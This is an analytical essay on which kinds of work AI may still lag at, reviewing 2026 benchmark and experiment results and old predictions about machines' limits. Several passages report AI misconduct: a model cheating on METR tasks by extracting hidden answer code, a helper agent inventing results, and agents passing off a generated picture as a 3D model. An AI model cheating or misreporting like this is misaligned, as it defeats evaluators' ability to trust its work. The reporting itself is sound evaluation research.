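An AI can practise negotiating against copies of itself and score points for good deals, so it may become very good at bargaining games. Real negotiators have private limits and long memories, and they may still disagree years later about who won. The people they represent also have to trust them. In a reader discussion at Understanding AI, someone asked how an arrested person could be sure a chatbot lawyer wasn't passing everything to the police. A foreign ministry would have a similar worry about an AI made abroad. Better bargaining skills wouldn't remove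 that worry, so planners should treat it as a question of access and consent.

Running a large organisation combines nearly every cause of lag. Second Thoughts considers an AI that has to turn $100,000 into a profit of $1 million. It would have to choose an idea, hire people, avoid swindlers and remember what it had learned months before. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test with a much simpler simulated vending business, in which every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

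A factory is easier in one respect, because counters and sensors report defects within minutes. Later AI might therefore tune an existing production line very well but still be poor at building a new one, which would mean dealing with builders, inspectors and late equipment. A planner who lists "manufacturing" as a weak area will miss this difference.

### What other lists include

Several people have listed what AI lacks, and their lists differ partly because they were answering different questions. Newman gathered staff from AI companies, universities and other organisations to ask what people do at work. His list in Second Thoughts includes managing complexity, planning while monitoring one's own progress, learning and memory, using outside information, judgement, and creativity. The participants weren't sure how deep these gaps went. Some might already be fixed by asking a model for 20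 ideas and then having it pick the best.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on a theory of human intelligence. It covers ten abilities, from general knowledge to speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because an AI with no lasting memory can still earn points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that even a score of 90% could hide a crippling weakness of this kind, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

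*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a more sceptical list, which includes hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency and reliability. It says language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with METR's observation by early 2025 that agents had become better at recovering from mistakes.

Learning from experience is the clearest point of agreement, appearing on all of these lists except Wei's. The people Newman consulted expected it to be one of the last barriers. Newman and the sceptic also doubt that AI can hold a long, complicated project together. The lists cover little physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills, and Newman set aside jobs with a large physical component, so these omissions don't mean they expect robots to do well.

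Wei is the only one of them to include human presence, such as a teacher who remembers a pupil's name. He includes it because people would value this more from a teacher, not because he thinks AI would be bad at remembering names. That preference could still limit what AI does, even though it isn't a missing ability.

### Scoring a task

A planner can score any task from 0 to 2 on each of the six causes. Before scoring, the planner should write down which AI and which year the scores are for. Large tasks should also be split into parts first, since designing a warehouse and managing its construction may score very differently. Each score needs a sentence of evidence so that others can challenge it.

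One severe weakness can be enough to stop an AI, so adding up the scores would repeat the mistake that Reynolds found in equal weights. It is better to look at the highest score and ask what would lower it. A 2 for weak demand might disappear as soon as somebody pays, but a 2 for learning on the job may remain until there is a breakthrough. Later AI is more likely to lag at a task that has several 2s with different remedies.

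In the first section's example, reviewing code for security holes would score 0 on most rows, because a reviewer can often prove that a hole exists by exploiting it. Managing warehouse construction might score 1 on most rows and 2 for errors, because a bad foundation can stay hidden until it is very expensive to replace. More inspections could lower the 2 to a 1. The scores are rough judgements, and a planner should change them when tests of real systems show they are wrong.

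| Cause | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising success | A cheap, reliable check takes minutes | The check is partial, or takes weeks | Success takes years to show, or experts disagree about what it is | |
| Recorded knowledge | The AI can read nearly everything it needs | Records have gaps, or their owners restrict access | The essential knowledge is secret or unwritten | |
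| Commercial demand | AI companies already train models for this work | Customers pay for similar work | Hardly anyone pays for this work or anything like it | |
| Accumulating errors | The task is short, or mistakes show at once and are easy to undo | The task is long but has regular checks | The task is long, and mistakes stay hidden or do permanent harm | |
| Learning on the job | A newcomer with good notes could do it | A newcomer needs several weeks | A talented newcomer needs months or years | |
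| Physical action | The work happens entirely on a computer | Ordinary workers can follow the AI's instructions, or existing machines can do it | The work needs rare manual skill in places that keep changing | |

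## Check the predictions against how AI performs in 2026

A planner who has scored a list of tasks on the six causes should next check whether AI struggles with the high-scoring ones. The ideal test would compare two tasks that differ in only one cause, such as the same job with and without a quick way to check the work, but researchers rarely run such tests. Most of the 2026 experiments cover one kind of work and a few models, and companies have since released newer models. Even so, the experiments support some of the predictions and give good reasons to doubt others.

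### Long tasks

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR pays skilled people to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster.

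An AI with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore little help to a planner deciding whether AI can do a particular job.

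The 80% horizon matters more when failures do serious harm. If it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of METR's original range, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives less than 5 minutes, but that is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An AI that can often write software that would take a person two days may still be much too unreliable to run a vaccine store unattended.

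The newest horizon estimates are hard to trust because METR has too few long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but according to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long. One lucky success can therefore change the estimate a lot, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating makes this worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time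 work. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data therefore seem to be a better guide to how quickly AI is improving on these tasks than to the length of task it can do today.

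Multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

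Horizons look much shorter on work inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success was below half even on the shorter tasks, whereas METR's lowest central estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours.

METR had warned of a gap like this. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and it found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The people whose times METR uses to measure task length also start with little background, so they probably take longer than an employee who already knows the code. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to other differences that METR acknowledges, such as that METR's tasks never involve working with other agents and rarely require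 careful use of a limited resource.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data such as OpenAI's show that METR's chart is badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can replace two days of a colleague's work. His claim about growth is less convincing, because success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose quickly, from 13% in March to 35% in October.

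OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is some evidence against Cotra's prediction that AI will help most with software and machine learning. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks may differ in length, and people may judge emails less strictly than code. Still, planners shouldn't assume that AI is strongest at programming.

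### Computer work and freelance projects

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests AI on office work that requires using several programs together, such as moving figures from an email to a spreadsheet and then to a website. It has 108 workflows, and the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes one system tested on these workflows, reports two scores. The completion score counts only tasks with a perfect final score, while the partial score is an average that includes credit for unfinished work. An agent that did nine tenths of every workflow but never submitted the form would get a partial score of 90% and a completion score of zero. The partial score helps a developer track progress, but a planner who needs the form submitted should look at the completion score.

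Scores also depend on the agent's tools. Most of the official results come from agents that could only click and type on the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* let its agent run commands directly as well. A higher score for an agent that can run commands might come from the extra tools, so it wouldn't show that the underlying model was better at using a desktop.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that is closer to whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of paid work, or about 25 hours each. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's.

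The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent scored only 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the newest results to July and gives the best score as 16.1%. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, but the best score had risen sixfold in under a year.

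When a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, Fable 5 produced a ring that looked good until the judges examined the prongs, which were crudely rounded. For a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

An automated judge would often miss a fake like that. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human reviewers did. To catch the fake picture, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and today's agents are weak at using such programs. This supports the prediction that AI will lag where success takes a lot of work to recognise.

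In the Index, AI also did no worse on tasks that take people longer, and in some cases it did slightly better. It could finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but it couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. The time a skilled person needs predicts AI success fairly well in software but hardly at all in mixed freelance work. This is a good reason to score tasks on several causes of failure and not to treat length by itself as a weakness.

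Even a score of 100% would leave much of a profession untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what an indecisive client wants and deal with the builder when something goes wrong months later.

Some evidence suggests that AI's abilities are less uneven than these examples imply. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it can't show whether laboratory or construction work is improving in the same way. Within office work, though, the result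 is a reason to expect many weak areas to improve along with the strong ones.

### Research with and without a score

Two experiments from mid-2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 research to do, and it failed badly in one and did very well in the other.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper on each question as they would a conference submission.

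The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had expected errors that the agent couldn't resolve.

The research itself was poor. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. Each agent had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose one after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their studies. Both agents stopped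 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. It made most of the same mistakes, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, a bias they disclose. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research. These are good reasons not to generalise very far, though a grader's bias would have to be extreme to turn an acceptable paper into a 1.

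In the successful experiment, AI agents tried to fix misbehaviour in other AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten alignment failures, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five tests. It could then read what the other agents had tried and try again.

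The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea for all seven, in 6.4 hours on average.

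In that comparison, each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, so some of the agents' winning margin may be luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a company could afford far more attempts by agents than by people.

Ease of checking probably explains much of why the same model did so well in one experiment and so badly in the other. Chen and colleagues' agents learned within an hour or so whether a change had helped, and could build on whatever worked. The agents writing conference papers received plenty of criticism but had no reliable way to tell whether a new approach was bringing them closer to a good paper.

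But the experiments differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents started every attempt in a fresh session with a file of earlier results, while the other agents had to keep one project in order for six days and gradually stopped following their instructions. The standards also differed. An agent can reduce a known fault in a small model by combining methods from the literature, but a good NeurIPS paper needs an original finding. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same question with and without a score.

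The quality of the score also mattered. When the agents optimised for only one test, their methods did not generalise. People had chosen and validated the collection of tests that prevented this, and it isn't clear that AI could have done so. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's new evaluation results. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

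An AI might therefore be excellent at improving a score and still poor at deciding what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this would be dangerous in alignment research. Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that neither it nor its supervisors notice. A developer might then release an unsafe system, believing it was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because people would know they had failed.

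The paper-writing experiment also provides some evidence on two other causes of lag. Agents were fairly good at correcting small errors. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five. This is more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' sample, which included only failed runs. But neither agent gave up on a failing project and started again. Agents may still have difficulty noticing that the whole plan is wrong, and checking each step more carefully wouldn't fix that.

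Kirgis and colleagues cite a test of learning from experience by researchers at Epoch AI. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game and could keep notes on what they had learned, but they did not improve after 30 attempts. A person would normally get better with that much practice, so the result supports the prediction that AI will struggle to learn on the job. However, the test covered only one board game, which is very different from work in a ministry.

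### Physical work

An AI that cannot do physical work might still be able to guide people through it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of people with very little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could not. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the full set of laboratory tasks.

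This fits the idea that instructions can't fully replace manual skill. It is weak evidence about crunch time, because the models were already old by late 2026, and a later model that could watch through a camera might teach much better. Experienced technicians might also get more out of AI's advice than novices do, since they can carry it out.

Neither the trial nor any of the other experiments described here involved robots. METR's closest study is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included self-driving. METR cautioned that its data for many of the added areas were less robust than its software data, and driving on a mapped road is very different from repairing a pump in a crowded factory. A planner should treat Cotra's guess about how soon AI will control robots as an open question.

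### Persuasion and judgement

The evidence on persuasion is strongly against the common assumption that AI will be weak wherever work depends on understanding other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI was reliably more persuasive even when these experts chose their own issues, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

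In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts they had coached could match it.

All of these conversations were in text, and nobody had to build a relationship over years or win a government's approval, so AI's ability to negotiate a treaty remains untested. But planners should not assume that AI will be unable to persuade people. An AI that served a hostile government or company could use the same skill to turn people against a treaty.

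People can't count on staying better than AI at forecasting either. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasting questions eventually get a definite answer, unlike many other judgements, such as whether a minister should have compromised earlier. Developers can therefore test a system on thousands of old questions.

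There is much less evidence about philosophy and strategy. One task in METR's November evaluation was to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people. This fits Cotra's expectation, but it is only one task. Scoring an argument is also easier than producing a good one, and the models may have lost some points for disagreeing with whoever set the standard.

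The closest evidence on strategy is the research agents' failure to abandon a bad plan. None of these experiments measured the results of an AI designing a policy or running an organisation for a year. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study of unpublished papers, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

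The verdicts below apply to the models each experiment tested. "Supported" means the evidence favours the prediction, even if the sample is small.

| Predicted weakness | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Work whose success is hard to recognise | Opus 4.8 did well with quick scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment and badly without them in Kirgis and colleagues' | Supported, but the experiments also differed in other ways |
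| Work that relies on unwritten or private knowledge | None of these experiments isolates it | Untested |
| Work that few customers pay for | None of these experiments isolates it | Untested |
| Long tasks | In METR's software tasks, success falls as human time rises; in the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects, it doesn't | Supported for software, contradicted for mixed freelance work |
| Learning on the job | Three models failed to improve over 30 attempts at a board game | Supported by one narrow test |
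| Guiding inexperienced people through physical work | Hong and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from mid-2025 models | Supported for older models |
| Work done by robots | None of these experiments used robots | Untested |
| Work far from software and machine learning | OpenAI's agents did better at communication than at some kinds of programming | Partly contradicted |
| Complete freelance projects | The best agent matched professionals on about 16% of them in July | Supported, but the score is rising fast |
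| Choosing and redesigning research | The original authors rejected both agents' papers | Supported by two cases |
| Persuasion | AI beat expert persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' text conversations | Contradicted |
| Forecasting | An AI system finished eighth in a 2025 tournament | Contradicted for questions with clear answers |
| Negotiation between governments | Tests of persuasion leave out mandates and long relationships | Untested |
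| Moral philosophy | Models did worse than people at scoring arguments in METR's November task | Supported by one task |
| Policy design and running organisations | None of these experiments followed a policy or an organisation over time | Untested |

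## Judge how long each weakness will last

The 2026 tests show what AI does badly now, but a warehouse that a planner orders today may not open until 2028 or later. By then AI may manage construction well, and the reason for choosing warehouses over code review may no longer apply. People have been predicting the limits of machines for decades, so planners can check how long such predictions have held.

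### Old predictions about what machines couldn't do

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus classed chess as an "uncomputable" game in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Journalists later claimed he had said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, but Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, found that he had only described a 1960 game in which a program lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus, a self-described "rank amateur", lost to a program himself in 1967 (*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, 2017). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline and 32 years after Dreyfus's report.

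Dreyfus (1965) made a serious argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that activities requiring human skills like a chess expert's trained eye would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". No computer can search every possible game of chess, because there are at least 10^120 of them, and nobody knows of a mathematical shortcut like the one for the matchstick game nim. A computer would therefore need rules for telling promising moves from pointless ones. Experts can tell the difference, but Dreyfus thought nobody could turn their skill into rules.

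Deep Blue was still a digital computer. It searched for strong moves, but it also had 700,000 grandmaster games in memory and favoured moves that had led to wins. The games recorded the grandmasters' moves, so nobody had to explain how they chose them. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he hadn't thought that a machine could use their skill this way.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a similar argument about driving in 2004. A truck driver turning left across traffic has to judge the size, position and danger of everything in view. They called it enormously difficult "at present" to put that knowledge into software, except for highly structured situations, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. Levy and Murnane (2005) repeated the example in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* and again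 limited the claim to the present, with the words "at least today".

Within a few years, seven Google cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, according to American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It*. A human driver sat in each car but seldom had to intervene. The cars later passed half a million miles without causing an accident. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, still thought that without a human they could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake.

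The project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis were operating in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). They completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo still serves only set areas, but it keeps enlarging them, as it did in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

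Levy and Murnane were right about 2004. Anyone who took "at present" to mean "for a generation" would have been wrong, as would anyone who saw Google's cars and expected driverless taxis everywhere by 2015. Progress came when engineers stopped trying to write a rule for every situation and collected data on what drivers do, much as Deep Blue used records of what grandmasters had played. Unwritten knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier when people's actions leave plenty of records, as with the millions left by chess players and drivers, than when they leave very few, as with a diplomat's private conversations.

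In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that the main difficulties in robots' perception and handling of objects were "unlikely to be fully resolved in the next decade or two". They also thought computers were unlikely to replace people over that time in jobs that need a lot of creativity or social intelligence. They knew such predictions could quickly become outdated. A 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had put city driving and reading the handwriting on cheques outside the routine tasks that computers could do. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks.

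In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne checked their earlier predictions. They conceded that AI could now replace people in many online conversations and in creative work that recombines existing ideas. In 2013 they had said that a computer would need a rich store of human knowledge and a way to score subtlety before it could make a subtle joke, and by 2023 language models had both. But they expected people to keep an advantage in long relationships that depend on meeting in person, in truly original ideas and in messy physical places.

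They also made new predictions, which have aged badly. They thought language models might already be close to the limit of what such systems could do, and that driverless vehicles would stay in structured, low-stakes places for now. They did allow for "major breakthroughs", and the reasoning models of 2024 may count as one. That makes the prediction about language models hard to score, and therefore hard for a planner to use.

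| Year | Claim | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Chess is "uncomputable" in practice | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | 32 years |
| 2004 | Computers can't easily replace drivers in traffic | Driverless taxis serve parts of 14 cities in 2026 | More than a decade, and longer outside those areas |
| 2013 | Robots won't fully match human perception and handling for a decade or two | The authors thought the limit still held in 2023 | At least a decade |
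| 2013 | Work that needs social intelligence is safe for a decade or two | The authors withdrew this for many online tasks in 2023 | Up to a decade online; still open in person |
| 2013 | Highly creative work is safe for decades | The authors withdrew this for recombining existing ideas in 2023 | Up to a decade for recombination; still open for original ideas |
| 2023 | Driverless vehicles will stay in structured, low-stakes places for now | Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 | Three years at most |

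People remember these claims because they were famous and later looked mistaken, and they rarely write about dull predictions that stayed true, so the table can't be used to calculate a survival rate. It does show that a good argument against one method can be right for decades and still fail as soon as somebody finds another.

### Benchmarks fall much faster

Levy and Murnane also thought that solving new problems was still human work. A garage's diagnostic computer can find only the faults its programmers foresaw, so a mechanic has to work out the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks test a similar ability by giving AI puzzles meant to be unlike any it has seen.

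AI scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 a month later. It puts AI into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the harness that the foundation uses to compare models. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.)

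On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Comparing that score with the 0.5% from March would confuse improvement in the model with improvement in the software around it. But the higher score matters too, because companies will use whatever software helps them get the work done. A planner who tests only a model without such software may expect a weakness to last longer than it will.

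FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the news site QbitAI. In between, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The corrections may explain some of the rise, but most of it must have come from better AI. Even if errors had hidden correct answers to 42% of the Tier 4 problems, the first score would have been only about 47%.

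These benchmarks are extreme cases. The Center for AI Safety's freelance projects have stayed difficult for longer, and the best agent still failed about five in six of them this July. But a planner who defines a weakness by a low score on a well-known test should be ready for that weakness to disappear within a year or two.

AI may score high on a test and still have much of the weakness. Popular tests mostly cover checkable tasks, which AI tends to learn first. Once a test is famous, developers can also make thousands of similar tasks and train on them. That training may not help much with a vaccine factory fault that nobody has seen before. Tests also leave out part of the job. FrontierMath gives AI finished questions with definite answers, but a mathematician has to find a question worth asking.

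Even a long record of success can hide a weakness. In 2016, AI beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Frey and Osborne describe how an amateur convincingly beat a Go-playing AI in 2023, with a computer's help, using tactics that weren't in the AI's training. Ordinary matches had given little sign of the problem, but an opponent who knew about it could exploit it at will. People who plan to rely on AI for biodefence or military advice should worry about this kind of failure even when test scores are excellent.

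### Rate each weakness

A planner needs to describe the weakness precisely enough that people could later agree it had gone. Sixty years later, Dreyfus's critics and defenders still argue about whether he meant that computers couldn't play good chess then or that they never could. "AI is bad at construction" would cause the same kind of dispute. A better version is "No AI available to the team can manage the construction of an ordinary warehouse, on time and within budget, with people doing only the physical work."

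The planner should then list the ways this could stop being true. A better model might learn to do the job. Builders might record enough of their decisions for AI to learn from them, as happened with chess and driving. Someone might also change the job so that the missing ability no longer matters. Frey and Osborne note that lamplighters lost their work once electric lights could be switched on from a substation, even though no engineer had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Wei thinks AI would far outdo people online if websites suited language models instead of human eyes and hands. For warehouses, the obvious change is prefabrication, which moves work from an irregular site into a factory where robots can do more of it. Dreyfus's list missed one method, so the planner should leave some probability for a method nobody has thought of.

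The next step is to estimate the chance that the weakness will remain when crunch time starts. This planner defines the start as the point at which AI makes AI research five times as fast. The probabilities below only illustrate the method.

| When crunch time starts | Chance of starting then | Chance the weakness still holds, if it starts then | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
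| 2029 to 2032 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| After 2032 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

Each entry in the third column has to be conditional on crunch time starting in that period. If crunch time starts in 2027, AI has probably improved faster than most people expected, and its construction management may have improved faster too. A planner who separately estimates when crunch time starts and when the weakness ends will probably overestimate the chance that the weakness lasts.

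The 60% applies only to the start. If AI-assisted research has a 50% chance of removing the weakness within the next six months, the weakness has a 30% chance of lasting that long.

The planner also has to say in advance what would show that the weakness had gone. One good sign would be independent surveyors confirming that an AI had managed three ordinary building projects from start to finish without anyone having to overrule it on a serious matter. A high score on a test of building schedules wouldn't be enough. Suppose the planner sees a 50% chance of such confirmation by December 2027 if the weakness is going to disappear before crunch time, and a 10% chance if it isn't, since the three projects might be unusually easy.

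If the sign appears, the chance that the weakness will hold falls from 60% to about 23%. (The calculation is 0.6 × 0.1, divided by the sum of 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.5.) If it doesn't appear, the chance rises to about 73%. The sign's absence is only weak evidence, because construction projects take a long time and builders may be slow to try AI even after it is good enough.

The planner should hold a review whenever a major new model comes out, and at least every six months, since the best like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about that time. This team could set dates in June and December 2027 and name the person who will look for the sign. Otherwise, the original estimate is likely to stay in the plan for years.

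### How much can rest on a missing ability?

In the first section's example, the team's year of construction added a third to the world's total. If AI learns the job and can do 300 times the team's work instead of 3 times, the same year adds only about 0.3%. With a 60% chance that the weakness lasts, the expected gain is about 20%. If the sign appeared and the chance fell to 23%, the expected gain would still be about 8%, compared with 0.1% for a year of code review.

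So a weakness can affect the choice even if it will probably disappear, as long as the gap is large enough and the two kinds of work are about equally useful. The average still includes a 40% chance that the year of construction adds almost nothing. One team can reasonably take that risk for a year, but a government would be unwise to take it with a ten-year programme, because even a weakness as persistent as the one in city driving might disappear in that time.

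An ability that AI lacks is a good reason to prioritize one useful preparation over another, or to commit staff for a year or two with reviews along the way. A larger or longer commitment should have another justification, such as protecting people before crunch time or starting a process that even a very capable AI couldn't hurry. If the only argument for a project is that AI won't be able to do the work, the planner should keep it small and easy to cancel.

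## Separate missing ability from delays that ability cannot remove

The team's warehouse would take time to build even if AI became an excellent construction manager, so a planner can rely on that delay more than on AI's present weakness in management. But a project that takes three years today usually includes both slow thinking and unavoidable waiting, and the planner has to separate them.

### What extra intelligence can't hurry

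In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what timescale. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain very little from a smarter biologist, just as an air force with no planes left gains nothing from more pilots.

Amodei imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it would still be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, laws and people's habits, systems too chaotic to predict, and the laws of physics. Starting early helps only with limits that time removes, such as an experiment that hasn't finished. It doesn't help with physical laws or chaos, since starting a forecast three years sooner won't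 make a chaotic system predictable far ahead.

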